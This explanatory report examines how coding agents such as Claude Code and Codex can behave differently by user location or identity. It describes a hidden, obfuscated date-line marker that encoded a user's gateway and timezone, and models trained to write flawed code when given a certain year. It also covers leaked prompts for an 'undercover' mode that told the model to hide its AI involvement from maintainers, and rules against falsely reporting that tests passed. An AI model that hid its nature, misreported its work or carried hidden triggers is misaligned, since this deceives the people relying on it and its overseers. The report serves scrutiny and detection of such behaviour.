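# Coding agents that behave differently by user location or identity, and how to detect it

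## Where a coding agent can branch on who and where the user is

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and change a developer's files and run commands on their computer. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The same agent can behave differently for two people who give it the same task, often because of an ordinary product decision, such as limiting a feature to paid plans. Other cases are stranger. Certain versions of Claude Code altered the date line of their prompts according to the user's timezone and network settings, and researchers have trained models that write sound code when the prompt gives one year and flawed code when it gives another.

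Whether a user can find such a difference depends mostly on whether it is in the software on their own computer, which they can examine, or on the provider's servers, which they can't.

### One request from start to finish

The *harness* is the software around the model. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and communicates with the provider's servers. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's context. The model can interact with the user's machine only through the harness.

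*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's harness, handles the request "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". Before sending anything from the user's computer, Codex collects its built-in instructions, which the user can replace with a file of their own, and a list of tools the model may call, including one that runs shell commands. It then adds a message about file permissions and network access, any standing instructions from the user or the project, a short description of the local environment, and finally the user's request. In Bolin's example, the environment description contains only the name of the shell and the working directory, `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`, so the prompt incidentally includes his username.

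Codex sends this package to the *base URL*, the network address for model requests, which the user can change in a configuration file. OpenAI's server then arranges the package into the final prompt and adds its own system message. The *system prompt* is the text that comes before the user's request, and the user usually can't see it. Here the harness and the provider each write part of it, so a complete copy of what left the computer would still lack the provider's part.

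The model first replies with a tool call to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command on the user's machine, appends the call and its output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model sends an ordinary message, such as a report that it has added the diagram. Each new prompt starts with the previous one, unchanged, so the server can reuse earlier computation. This also makes the traffic easier to inspect, because until Codex condenses a long conversation, the latest request contains everything the client sent before it. Some of the model's reasoning in that request is encrypted.

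Claude Code runs the same kind of cycle and has more information about the user: the current branch, uncommitted changes, recent commit history, project instructions and notes from earlier sessions. It can also run any command the user could, so the model can look up facts the harness left out. For example, `date` prints the timezone, and `git log` prints the names and email addresses of the people who wrote the code.

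### Four places for a condition

The **client program** is the part of the harness on the user's machine. Codex's client is open source, so anyone can search it for code that checks a timezone. Claude Code ships as a compiled program, so users must reverse-engineer it to read its logic.

Even someone who reads all of a program's code may not know how it will behave, because the provider can often set its *feature flags*, or switches, remotely for each account. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes a small case. Versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 of Claude Code could export a log entry called a safety event. A session on those versions stops exporting it the next time it refreshes its flags, even if no new software is installed, while a session that never fetches flags, such as one running through Amazon's cloud, can keep exporting it. Two users with identical programs can therefore see different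 behavior. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that stops the fetching and leaves every flag at its built-in default (Anthropic, 2026), so a tester can hold the flags constant.

The second place is the **prompt** that the client assembles. A condition here may be an instruction ("if the user writes in French, ...") or a fact inserted for a later component to read. The user can capture the prompt with one of Claude Code's logging options, which writes each full request, including the system prompt, to a folder on disk. Third-party tools also do this. In June 2025 Willison tried claude-trace, which saves requests and responses as files.

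Capturing an agent's traffic can miss requests or change the signals the agent branches on. *Peeking into Claude Code* (2026) first used an ordinary proxy, which captured telemetry, configuration and update requests but no model prompt. It captured the prompt only after patching the function that Claude Code uses for its network calls. Pointing the base URL at one's own logging server is also easy, but it changes a signal that a condition might depend on. It also misses traffic, because at least two checks go straight to Anthropic's address whatever the base URL, according to Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol*.

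The **provider's servers** can add text to a request, send it to a different model or refuse it, and the user sees only the effects. For example, when a Claude model refuses a request, Anthropic's servers can retry it on another model. Claude Code's logs mark the retry, but only because Anthropic chose to report it. Requests may also pass through a *gateway*, a server between the harness and the provider that an employer, a router service or a reseller may run. Whoever runs the gateway can read and rewrite every prompt, and a developer who only connects through it can't see what happens inside it.

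The last place an agent can branch is in the **model's weights**, the numbers that training adjusts. Training can make a model respond differently to a particular word or date, even if no line of code mentions it. Outsiders can only send prompts to a closed model such as Claude and study its answers. They can download and examine an open model's weights, but the weights contain no readable list of the conditions that change its behavior.

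### What each place can read

The signals differ in who can see them and in how much trouble it takes to change them.

| Signal | Who can read it | How the user can vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Timezone | Client program; servers and model if the client sends it or the model looks it up | Easily, with one setting for one session |
| Locale (the system's language and region setting) | As for timezone | Easily, with one setting |
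| Base URL | Client program; the server at that address knows it was contacted | One setting, plus a working gateway |
| IP address | Whatever server receives the connection | A VPN, or a machine in another country |
| Account type | Client program and provider's servers | A second account, often a paid one |
| Commit history | Client program; servers and model once it enters the prompt | A copy of the repository with rewritten names and dates |
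| Language of the request | All four places | Easily, by translation |

Even when a signal is easy to change, changing it may alter something else or create an unusual combination of signals. Translating a request also changes its wording, and the model may answer differently for that reason alone. Two accounts on different plans probably also differ in age and usage. Claude Code works with most VPNs, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, but a VPN doesn't change the computer's timezone, so a user could have a Paris IP address and a Shanghai timezone, a combination few real users have.

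The base URL is the hardest of these to test in isolation. By default, Claude Code sends certain scheduling hints when it connects directly to Anthropic, but not when it uses a custom base URL. One form of streaming for tool calls is also off by default on a custom base URL. Someone who switches to a custom base URL to see whether it affects the code the agent writes therefore changes both of these defaults as well.

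### Collecting, sending and acting

Reports about a suspicious agent often confuse three events. A program *collects* a signal, such as the timezone, when it reads the value into memory. It *sends* the signal when the value leaves the machine. Something *acts* on the signal when the outcome depends on it. Reading the program's code can establish that it collects a signal, and a captured request can establish that it sends one. Establishing that something acts on the signal takes either code that visibly makes the decision or a difference in behavior.

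Claude Code has an optional setting that derives a repository's identity from its Git configuration and attaches it to usage records, which an organization can send to its own monitoring system. Anthropic states that its own telemetry drops these identity fields. An analyst who found only the code that reads the repository's address could easily suspect that Anthropic receives it, but that code alone would not show where the address is sent.

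*Claude Code Tracing* (2026) reports another case, a line at the start of a captured request that gave the client's version, how the user had started it (`cli`, the command line) and a short code, `7aefd`. Anthropic describes this line as an attribution block containing the version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. Anthropic's server removes the block before processing if it arrives first and unaltered. Any other server receives it as part of the prompt, so it can reach the model. Anthropic says it reads the block for attribution, but a captured request cannot show what decisions, if any, follow from that.

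The three steps don't always come in sequence. A client can act on a signal locally without sending anything, and a server can act on an IP address that no client program collected, because the address comes with the connection. In *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, the Chinese security company Antiy graded the evidence on the date-line marker separately for some of these steps. It rated the client's checks as moderately to strongly supported, and any use of the result on Anthropic's servers as inference.

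### Disclosed and undisclosed conditions

Remote Control lets a Claude Code user follow and steer a session from a phone or browser while the session keeps running on their own computer. Since version 2.1.196, released on June 29, 2026, Claude Code has disabled the feature whenever the base URL points anywhere other than `api.anthropic.com`. Anthropic announced the restriction in the release notes and also records it in the reference entry for the base URL setting. *Major Updates in Claude Code v2.1.194–v2.1.196* (Ishikawa, 2026), published a day after the release notes, lists Remote Control among the changes that might affect existing setups. According to Anthropic's *Remote Control*, users can restore the feature by unsetting the base URL variable.

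This condition depends on the user's network setup and is fully disclosed. The *trigger*, the condition that switches on a different behavior, is a base URL with a hostname that isn't Anthropic's. The *triggered behavior*, what changes when the trigger is present, is that Remote Control becomes unavailable. Anthropic says the limit is for consistency, since the feature was already off for people who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The limit is not very surprising, because all Remote Control traffic passes through Anthropic's servers, which also store the transcript while the feature is connected. Remote Control's published conditions also include a subscription and a claude.ai login, and it does not accept an API key.

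A user could confirm the restriction with a *paired test*, which runs the same task twice with one condition changed and compares the results. The user would start the same version of Claude Code from the same account and folder, once with the base URL unset and once with it pointing at a gateway. A fixed rule in the client should give the same result every time, so a single pair is nearly enough. Detecting differences in the model's writing takes many more runs, because a model can answer the same prompt in several ways. A mismatch between two captured prompts is also weak evidence of a condition on the user, because requests can vary for unrelated reasons. For example, Bolin reports that an early bug in Codex caused it to list some external tools in an inconsistent order.

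Disclosure can also be partial. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code reserves "a small set of diagnostics and defaults" for direct connections. The company names some of them and warns that the set varies by release. A developer who connects through a gateway therefore knows that differences exist, but not all the differences in the version they are running.

Users can find an undisclosed condition only by examining the agent's code, traffic or behavior. Some undisclosed conditions are bugs or undocumented defaults. The term *backdoor* is narrower and means a hidden trigger, along with the behavior it sets off, that someone deliberately planted in software or in a model's weights. The Remote Control rule is not a backdoor because Anthropic published it.

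Some differences in how users are treated can't be detected by comparing the code the agent writes for them. For example, under the terms in place in May 2026, Anthropic kept consumer users' data for five years if they allowed its use for improving models and for 30 days if they did not. The standard period for commercial accounts was 30 days.

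## The hidden date-line marker in Claude Code

Version 2.1.196 of Claude Code contained two rules that depended on the base URL. Anthropic announced one, the limit on Remote Control, in the release notes. The other had been in the program, unannounced, for almost three months. This second rule changed the punctuation of the prompt sentence "Today's date is 2026-06-30." to record what kind of address the base URL pointed to and whether the computer was set to a mainland Chinese timezone.

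*Prompt steganography* means hiding information in ordinary-looking prompt text. Developers who reverse-engineered Claude Code published the mechanism on June 30, 2026, and an Anthropic engineer confirmed it within about a day. The published analyses give closely matching accounts of what the client did, but they don't establish what Anthropic's servers did with the information.

### The steps in the code

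A model has no clock, so Claude Code includes the date in the context it sends with each request. A pseudonymous web developer, Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published a cleaned-up copy of the code that wrote the date sentence in version 2.1.196. It works like this:

1. The program reads `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the environment variable that sets the base URL. If the user hasn't set it, or if it points to `api.anthropic.com`, the code stops and writes the ordinary sentence.
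2. Otherwise it takes the hostname from the base URL and checks whether the computer's timezone is `Asia/Shanghai` or `Asia/Urumqi`.
3. It compares the hostname with a list of domains. The hostname matches if it equals an entry or is a subdomain of one.
4. It looks for 11 keywords anywhere in the hostname.
5. It writes the sentence. Steps 3 and 4 determine the apostrophe in "Today's", and the timezone determines the separator in the date.

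According to *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026), the domain list has 147 entries. The first is `cn`, which matches every hostname under China's country domain and makes later entries such as `antgroup-inc.cn` redundant. Many of the others belong to large Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and JD.com. The list also includes domains whose names suggest services that relay or resell access to Claude, such as `claude-opus.top`, `openclaude.me` and `anyrouter.top`.

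The keywords are names of Chinese AI developers and their services, such as `deepseek`, `moonshot` and `zhipu`. One of them, `xaminim`, is `minimax` spelled backwards. Because a keyword can match anywhere in the hostname, the check would also have matched a university server named after the minimax algorithm in game theory.

The four possible apostrophes look almost the same on screen, but a computer stores each as different bytes. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026) lists the bytes for each apostrophe and for the two separators.

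| What the code found | What it wrote | Unicode code point | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostname matches neither list | `'` in "Today's" | U+0027 | `27` |
| Hostname matches the domain list only | `’` in "Today’s" | U+2019 | `e2 80 99` |
| Hostname contains a keyword only | `ʼ` in "Todayʼs" | U+02BC | `ca bc` |
| Hostname matches both lists | `ʹ` in "Todayʹs" | U+02B9 | `ca b9` |
| Timezone is not Shanghai or Urumqi | `-` in the date | U+002D | `2d` |
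| Timezone is Shanghai or Urumqi | `/` in the date | U+002F | `2f` |

Schmalbach reproduced the function on his own computer and ran it on several combinations of address and timezone. In one, the base URL was `https://api.deepseek.com` and the timezone was Berlin. The address isn't Anthropic's, so the code continues past the first step. No entry in the domain list covers `api.deepseek.com`, but the hostname contains `deepseek`, which selects the apostrophe U+02BC. The Berlin timezone leaves the hyphens alone. The result is `Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30.`

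In another, the base URL was `https://deepseek.cn` and the timezone was Shanghai. This hostname ends in `.cn`, so it matches the domain list, and it also contains a keyword. The two matches together select U+02B9, and the timezone changes the hyphens to slashes: `Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30.`

The sentence therefore encodes whether the hostname is on the domain list, whether it contains a keyword, and whether the timezone is Chinese. These three bits allow eight possible sentences. They don't identify the hostname itself, so requests through Baidu's domain and through `anyrouter.top` would carry the same apostrophe, although Baidu is a search company and `anyrouter.top` looks like a reseller.

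One of the eight sentences is the ordinary one, so someone reading the prompt could not tell a direct connection to Anthropic from a connection through an unlisted gateway by a user outside the two timezones.

Claude Code checked the timezone only when the user had set a custom base URL, so a user in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic got the ordinary sentence. Being in China was therefore not enough to trigger the marker, though much of the coverage described it as a way of flagging Chinese users, as in the headline of The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). Using a VPN was not enough either, since the function does not look up the public IP address, inspect network interfaces or search for VPN software, Schmalbach found. With a custom base URL, the timezone alone could change the date even without a match on either list. But the code compares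 timezone names, so a computer set to Hong Kong or Singapore, where clocks show the same time as in Shanghai, would not match.

### Keeping the lists out of a text search

Searching Claude Code's files for a word like `baidu` to see whether it treats Chinese services differently would have missed these lists. The program stored both in encoded form and decoded them only when it ran.

The encoding has two layers. The first is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Claude Code applied it to every character with the same key, 91. The letter `c` has the character code 99, which is 01100011 in binary, and 91 is 01011011. They differ in three bits, so the result is 00111000, or 56, the code for the character `8`. The second layer is base64, a standard way of writing bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols. The domain list starts with `cn` and a comma.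 XOR turns those three characters into `85w`, and base64 turns `85w` into `ODV3`.

Applying XOR again with the same key restores the original text, and the key was in the same code as the lists, so anyone who found the function could decode them in minutes. Schmalbach says the encoding is not serious encryption and is just enough to defeat a casual search. Only the lists were encoded, and the two timezone names appear as ordinary text in Thereallo's copy.

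The encoding is evidence of intent, because a developer had to decide to encode those two lists. A shortened function name such as `Zup` isn't, since build tools routinely shorten names in programs like this one. The encoding doesn't show whom the developer wanted to hide the lists from, because the operators of reseller gateways could search the program as easily as its ordinary users could.

### How developers found it

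According to The Decoder, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 was the first to expose the marker. The title of the r/ClaudeAI post, as reproduced by KOCPC (2026), accused Anthropic of embedding "spyware" in Claude Code and trying to hide it. IT之家's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026), a Chinese news report of July 1, says the post went up the day before and that LegitMichel777 had reverse-engineered version 2.1.196. Antiy's date for the post, March 2026, can't be right, because the first version with the marker came out on April 2 and the post analyzed a version from the end of June. Antiy may have confused the post with the start of the experiment, which Anthropic places in March.

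Thereallo, who was inspecting Claude Code for privacy reasons, also described the code on June 30. The post includes the program file's digital signature, which names Anthropic and is timestamped June 29, so the code is very unlikely to have come from a tampered copy. Thereallo hadn't set a base URL, so the marker was inactive on that computer and the prompt would have looked normal. Thereallo found the condition by reading the code and would have missed it by watching only the computer's traffic.

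Schmalbach established that the code first appeared in version 2.1.91. Version 2.1.90 inserted the date into a fixed sentence, but 2.1.91 passed the date through a new function that first read the base URL. He found the same behavior in 2.1.92 and in the Linux package of 2.1.196. In that package, the function that writes the sentence has a different name than in Thereallo's copy of 2.1.196, whose signature is in the format that Apple's computers use. The marker was therefore in at least two separate builds of 2.1.196.

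Anthropic's changelog for April 2 lists a new way to disable shell commands in skills, a change to the feedback command and several other items, but does not mention the date line.

Sources disagree about who wrote a further verification report, published on GitHub and covering versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, describes the report without naming its author. Agentpedia credits it to the security researcher Adnane Khan and quotes him as finding the claims "verified true in every material particular". 机器之心's *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026) credits it to the developer who wrote the Reddit post. If that is correct, the report is not independent confirmation. The case doesn't depend on it, though, because Schmalbach and engineers at Antiy each examined the client and found the same checks.

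These analyses cover five version numbers between 2.1.91 and 2.1.196, but none of the hundred between 2.1.92 and 2.1.193. The marker was probably there throughout, since it was present at both ends and the Anthropic engineer who confirmed it mentioned no interruption.

### Where a marked request went

The marker appeared only when the base URL wasn't Anthropic's, so a marked request always went to someone else's server first. As Schmalbach points out, Anthropic could read the marker only if that server passed the prompt on intact. The Decoder's claim that Anthropic could read it instantly is true only in that case. Schmalbach says he captured no live traffic, so he does not claim that every gateway forwarded the marker.

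Some marked requests may never have reached Anthropic. Developers can point Claude Code at another company's server to use that company's model. If a DeepSeek model answered a request to `api.deepseek.com`, only DeepSeek received the marker. If DeepSeek's server had instead passed the request to Claude, the apostrophe would have shown Anthropic that it came through a rival's address.

That second possibility probably explains why the marker was in the prompt. A reseller's gateway connects to Anthropic from its own IP address and with its own account, so Anthropic can't see the customer's connection. Anthropic's gateway documentation distinguishes the parts of a request that a gateway must forward unchanged from those it may read and drop. A reseller could drop a separate tracking field without breaking anything, but it had to forward some prompt for the model to answer. A marker inside an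 ordinary sentence had a good chance of reaching Anthropic, which could then connect it to the reseller's account. The prompt didn't have to identify anyone for this to work, although Thereallo's copy of the code shows that the same block of context also included the user's email address in plain text when the program had it.

All of this concerns what Anthropic could have done. Thereallo wrote only that Anthropic "probably" read the marker on its servers. An engineer later said the code was there to prevent abuse, which suggests that someone at Anthropic meant to read the marker, but the engineer didn't say what happened to marked requests or accounts. Antiy listed possible server-side uses, including blocking the user, switching to a weaker model and changing the model's behavior, but graded these as inference. It also compared the marker with the backdoored models in Anthropic's *Sleeper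 Agents* research. None of these analyses tested whether Claude answered marked requests differently.

Many Chinese users linked the marker to a wave of account bans. 虎嗅网's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic had banned almost all users in China over the preceding days. The columnist had lost one of two accounts on Claude's Max plan. A summary above the column says that Anthropic chose which accounts to ban using hidden identification in the client, among other methods. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the column offers no evidence that the marker led to any particular ban. The marker also can't explain any bans of users who connected directly to Anthropic, because they never sent it.

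### Resellers, distillation and the March experiment

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, responded on X that the code was "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to stop unauthorized resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger protections, which he did not specify, and had been meaning to remove this one for a while. Claude Code's leaked source also contains a set of decoy tools with the same purpose.

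The program supports his account of its purpose. Four of the 11 keywords refer to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic accused these companies in February 2026 of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The reseller domains fit the other half of his explanation. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and The Decoder reports that many developers there get access with foreign phone numbers and credit cards. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, cites a *Washington Post* finding that resellers charge as little as $12 for subscriptions that can cost $100 a month.

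Entries for companies such as JD.com and Bilibili are harder to explain, since neither is known mainly for reselling Claude or training rival models. Anthropic may have wanted to find any large Chinese company that used Claude through a gateway, but Shihipar's post doesn't discuss the lists.

Shihipar's "March" may refer to the start of the project inside Anthropic, since the marker was absent from version 2.1.90 and reached users in 2.1.91 on April 2. Agentpedia calls the March description unconfirmed and says that no source quotes Anthropic using it. That caution is out of date, because The Decoder quotes Shihipar directly.

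The marker had already been in Claude Code for ten weeks when the US government decided on June 12 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. That decision therefore can't have been the reason for the marker, though Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests it may have triggered the experiment.

*偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026), a report for the Chinese developer site CSDN, points out that in its response Anthropic neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why it had not told users.

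Thereallo thought the aim was reasonable but objected to the concealment. Thereallo considered a custom base URL that points to a known reseller a useful signal, but wrote that Anthropic could have sent it in a documented field or described the check in the release notes. Schmalbach agrees that Anthropic has good reasons to look for unofficial resellers, but thinks it could have blocked them openly or told users that prompts may contain information about how a request was routed.

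Shihipar did not make the obvious case for secrecy, which is that a reseller who knows about a check can try to avoid it. Two critics, LegitMichel777 and Thereallo, said the check was easy to evade anyway, and Thereallo concluded that it mostly affected ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups. Anthropic supports the use of gateways through `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, and employers and researchers use them for reasons unrelated to resale. Ease of evasion is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a reseller has to know or suspect that a check exists before evading it, and this one remained out of public view for almost three months. But the check therefore depended on users not knowing about it, so Anthropic would have had difficulty disclosing it fully and keeping it useful.

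### Which release removed it

Shihipar wrote that the team had merged the change and that the marker should be gone in "tomorrow's release". Agentpedia identifies the release as 2.1.197, but the dates fit a later version better.

Anthropic's *v2.1.197* gives a release time of 17:56 on June 30, and its notes mention only a new model, Claude Sonnet 5. If that time is in UTC, it was 01:56 on July 1 in Beijing, which would explain why Agentpedia dates the release to the early hours of July 1. IT之家, writing on the afternoon of July 1 in China, says Shihipar posted that same day. In both US and Chinese time, then, 2.1.197 appears to have come out on about the same date as his post, not the day after.

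The next two versions, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199, are better candidates. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.199* (2026) dates 2.1.199 to 01:58 UTC on July 2, when it was still the evening of July 1 in California. The time difference could also explain why IT之家 expected the removal on July 2 and 屠 expected it on July 1.

The removal could still have gone into 2.1.197 without a mention, and Anthropic's summaries don't show whether it did. The introduction to Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), which covers versions 2.1.195 to 2.1.201, mentions the new model, a browser extension and a radio feature, among other things, but not the date line. According to Malwarebytes, Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the incident as of July 7. The security company Penligent notes that no advisory from Anthropic gives the full range of affected versions.

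Version 2.1.196 is the last in which anyone has confirmed the marker, and it is unclear which release removed it. Someone could settle this by comparing the date function in 2.1.196 with the same function in the next three versions, as Schmalbach did for 2.1.90 and 2.1.91.

### Spyware, backdoor or fingerprinting

LegitMichel777 called the code spyware because it sent information about the user's system without the user's knowledge. The post described this as "a fundamental violation of user trust" and stressed that Claude Code has full access to files and the command line. That access justifies holding the program to a high standard, but the marker used it to collect only the base URL and the timezone. Antiy, which is very critical of Anthropic, found no public evidence of information theft beyond the marker and judged the evidence insufficient to call it spyware.

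Reddit users were divided too. Agentpedia reports that the most popular thread had about 1,500 upvotes but an approval ratio of 0.73, which is low for a popular post. The top commenter argued that ordinary software collects far more. On Claude Code's GitHub page, a user complained that the marker was unacceptable without disclosure and consent. These positions are compatible, because the complaint was about disclosure and consent rather than the amount of data collected.

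Antiy prefers the term "backdoor risk". The marker was a backdoor in the broad sense of a deliberately planted hidden trigger. A custom base URL together with a match on one of the lists or timezones triggered a change in punctuation. But many readers will take "backdoor" to mean a secret way into a computer, and nothing in the published code gave Anthropic access that Claude Code did not already have. Part of Antiy's concern is that a company could in future use a hidden signal in a prompt to control how the model behaves, since the signal reaches the model as well as the server.

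Schmalbach's phrase, "covert route fingerprinting", fits the evidence best. "Route" is accurate because the code classified the path a request took, and "covert" because the program encoded its lists and disguised the result. "Fingerprinting" slightly overstates what the marker can do, since three bits sort requests into only eight groups and can't identify a person. Schmalbach thought the Reddit post described the mechanism correctly but gave it too broad a label. Thereallo said the feature was not malicious, but argued that concealing it made Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe.

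Belanger reports that privacy advocates saw the code as evidence that Anthropic was willing to cross lines to watch its users. The company was vulnerable to this criticism because it had earlier refused to let the US government use Claude for surveillance of people in the United States.

### Alibaba's ban and later changes

On July 3, Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code for work, effective July 10. The memo, which Belanger quotes from the *South China Morning Post*, said the tool had been found to carry "back-door risks" and was now on a list of high-risk software. China's vulnerability database also issued a warning about Claude Code. Antiy writes that its own assessment agrees with that of the relevant national authorities.

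Alibaba had other reasons to act. In June, Anthropic had accused it of the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude. Belanger writes that an anonymous source told Reuters Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. A tool that reports the use of a Chinese company's gateway increases that risk, whether or not the tool is insecure. The ban shows that Alibaba took the marker seriously, but it adds no technical evidence about what the marker did.

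On November 3, Anthropic added a field called `anthropic.custom_base_url` to the monitoring records that Claude Code can export. The field has a descriptive name and a changelog entry, much as Thereallo had proposed. But these records go to a monitoring system that the customer chooses, so the field would not by itself help Anthropic find a reseller.

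## Staff prompts, decoy tools and remote flags in Claude Code's leaked source

Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's original source on March 31, 2026, with version 2.1.88. The date-line marker appeared two days later, so the leaked code doesn't contain it, and developers had to reverse-engineer Claude Code to find it three months after the leak. The leaked code does contain other conditions that depend on who the user is. The most far-reaching was whether the user worked for Anthropic.

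### How version 2.1.88 exposed the source

Before each release, a build tool combines Claude Code's source files into one program that is hard to read. A *source map* is a debugging file that links each part of such a program to the original code, and it can contain that code, including comments. Version 2.1.88 was released with a 59.8 MB source map, which security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the same day.

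The Hacker News (2026) reported that the leak exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the map also pointed to an archive of the source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

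Copies of the leaked source spread across GitHub within hours. According to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), GitHub responded to Anthropic's takedown request by acting against a network of 8,100 repositories, and the next day Anthropic withdrew the request for all but one repository and 96 copies of it.

Anthropic confirmed that the code was its own, so the conditions in it are almost certainly real. But the leak covered only the client program as it stood on one day. Where a condition depended on Anthropic's servers, the source shows what the client requested but not what the servers did.

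### Different instructions for staff

The source repeatedly checks whether the variable `USER_TYPE` equals `ant`, the value for Anthropic employees. If it does, the model gets a different system prompt.

| Subject | Public prompt | Staff prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Be extra concise" | At most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response |
| Role | Get to the point and try the simplest approach first | Mention a user's misconception or a nearby bug: "You're a collaborator, not just an executor" |
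| Reporting results | None of the staff rules | Never say that all tests pass when some failed, and never present broken work as finished; don't hedge results that are confirmed |
| Checking work | None of the staff rules | Run the tests and read their output before reporting that a task is complete |
| Comments in code | None of the staff rules | Write none unless the reason for the code isn't obvious, and leave existing ones alone |

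Staff sessions also required a verification agent for larger tasks, such as those that edited three or more files or changed infrastructure. This second agent was told to try to break what the first had built. It could read the project and run commands but not change the project's files, and it had to give the exact command and output for each check. If it failed the work, the main agent could not overrule it and had to fix the problem and resubmit the work. The verification agent's prompt warned it about two known bad habits: writing "PASS" without running the check, and approving work because the first 80% looked good.

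The word limits in the leaked staff prompt are a reason to be cautious about concluding that Anthropic kept a better product for itself. Anthropic added the same limits, 25 and 100 words, to the public prompt on April 16. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company had tested them internally for several weeks without seeing a problem. One evaluation in a broader set then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20. The staff prompt was therefore probably part of that internal test, and on this point the public had the better instructions.

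The honest-reporting rules and the verification agent may have been trials too. Their text alone doesn't show how much they improved the code that staff received. Still, users who wanted a warning about failing tests could fairly complain that their prompt lacked one.

Treating staff differently also made it harder for Anthropic to find a bug. A change on March 26 was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared that reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the problem, partly because of an unrelated server-side experiment that ran only for staff. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and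 fixed the bug on April 10. It later said that more of its staff would use the exact public build.

### Undercover mode

Anthropic's employees also use Claude Code on public, open-source projects. For this work, the staff build had an "undercover" mode that added rules to the system prompt for writing commit messages and pull requests. The rules banned model codenames, version numbers of unreleased models, and the names of internal projects and Slack channels. They also banned the phrase "Claude Code", "any mention that you are an AI" and the line that credits Claude as a co-author.

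The mode was on in staff builds unless the program identified the repository as internal. Employees could force it on but not off.

One reading is that the mode existed to prevent leaks. A comment in the code gives that reason: "This guards against model codename leaks." Most of the banned items are internal names, and keeping the mode on in doubtful cases makes sense because published information is hard to take back. Anthropic had a similar safeguard that searched each finished build for model codenames. The ban on co-author lines could also fit, if such a line might name an unreleased model. Ordinary users can turn those lines off too, so a commit without one is not unusual.

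The other reading is that Anthropic was deceiving the maintainers of open-source projects. Claude Code is a public product, so hiding its name or the involvement of an AI protects no secret. The prompt also included the instruction "Do not blow your cover." Alex Kim, an independent developer who analyzed the leak, accepted hiding codenames but wrote that "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing". Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quotes him and reports that Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment.

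Leak prevention probably explains the mode, but it doesn't explain the ban on mentioning AI. A narrower rule could have protected the codenames while letting maintainers know how a contribution was written. Kim's wording goes a little further than the published rules, which require the model to leave out certain information but not to claim a human author. The source doesn't show how many contributions employees made in this mode.

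Scientific American describes the mode without mentioning that it was only for staff. In the public version, the build tool had reduced the mode's functions to empty stubs, so the mode never hid Claude's role in ordinary users' work.

### A request for decoy tools

Anthropic later said the date-line marker was partly meant to protect against distillation, and the leaked source contained another measure with that purpose. When it was active, Claude Code added a field called `anti_distillation`, with the value `fake_tools`, to its requests so that Anthropic's server would insert definitions of nonexistent tools into the system prompt. This was meant to spoil the data for anyone who recorded Claude Code's traffic to train a competing model, since that model could learn from the fake definitions.

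The client added the field only if four conditions held together:

1. Anthropic had compiled the feature into that build.
2. The user had started Claude Code from the command line.
3. The session used Anthropic's own API.
4. A feature flag, `tengu_anti_distill_fake_tool_injection`, was on.

A user could check the second and third conditions from their own setup and look for the first by searching the program for the field's name. The fourth depended on a value from Anthropic. If a captured request contained the field, all four conditions held for that session. A missing field meant that at least one had failed, but the request alone would not show which.

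The server added the decoys after the request left the user's computer, so even a request with the field would not contain them. The leak therefore doesn't show what the decoys looked like, how many accounts had them, or whether they ever affected ordinary users' answers.

A second measure had Anthropic's server replace the model's text between tool calls with a summary. The code limited that one to staff.

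### Branches removed from the build and flags fetched later

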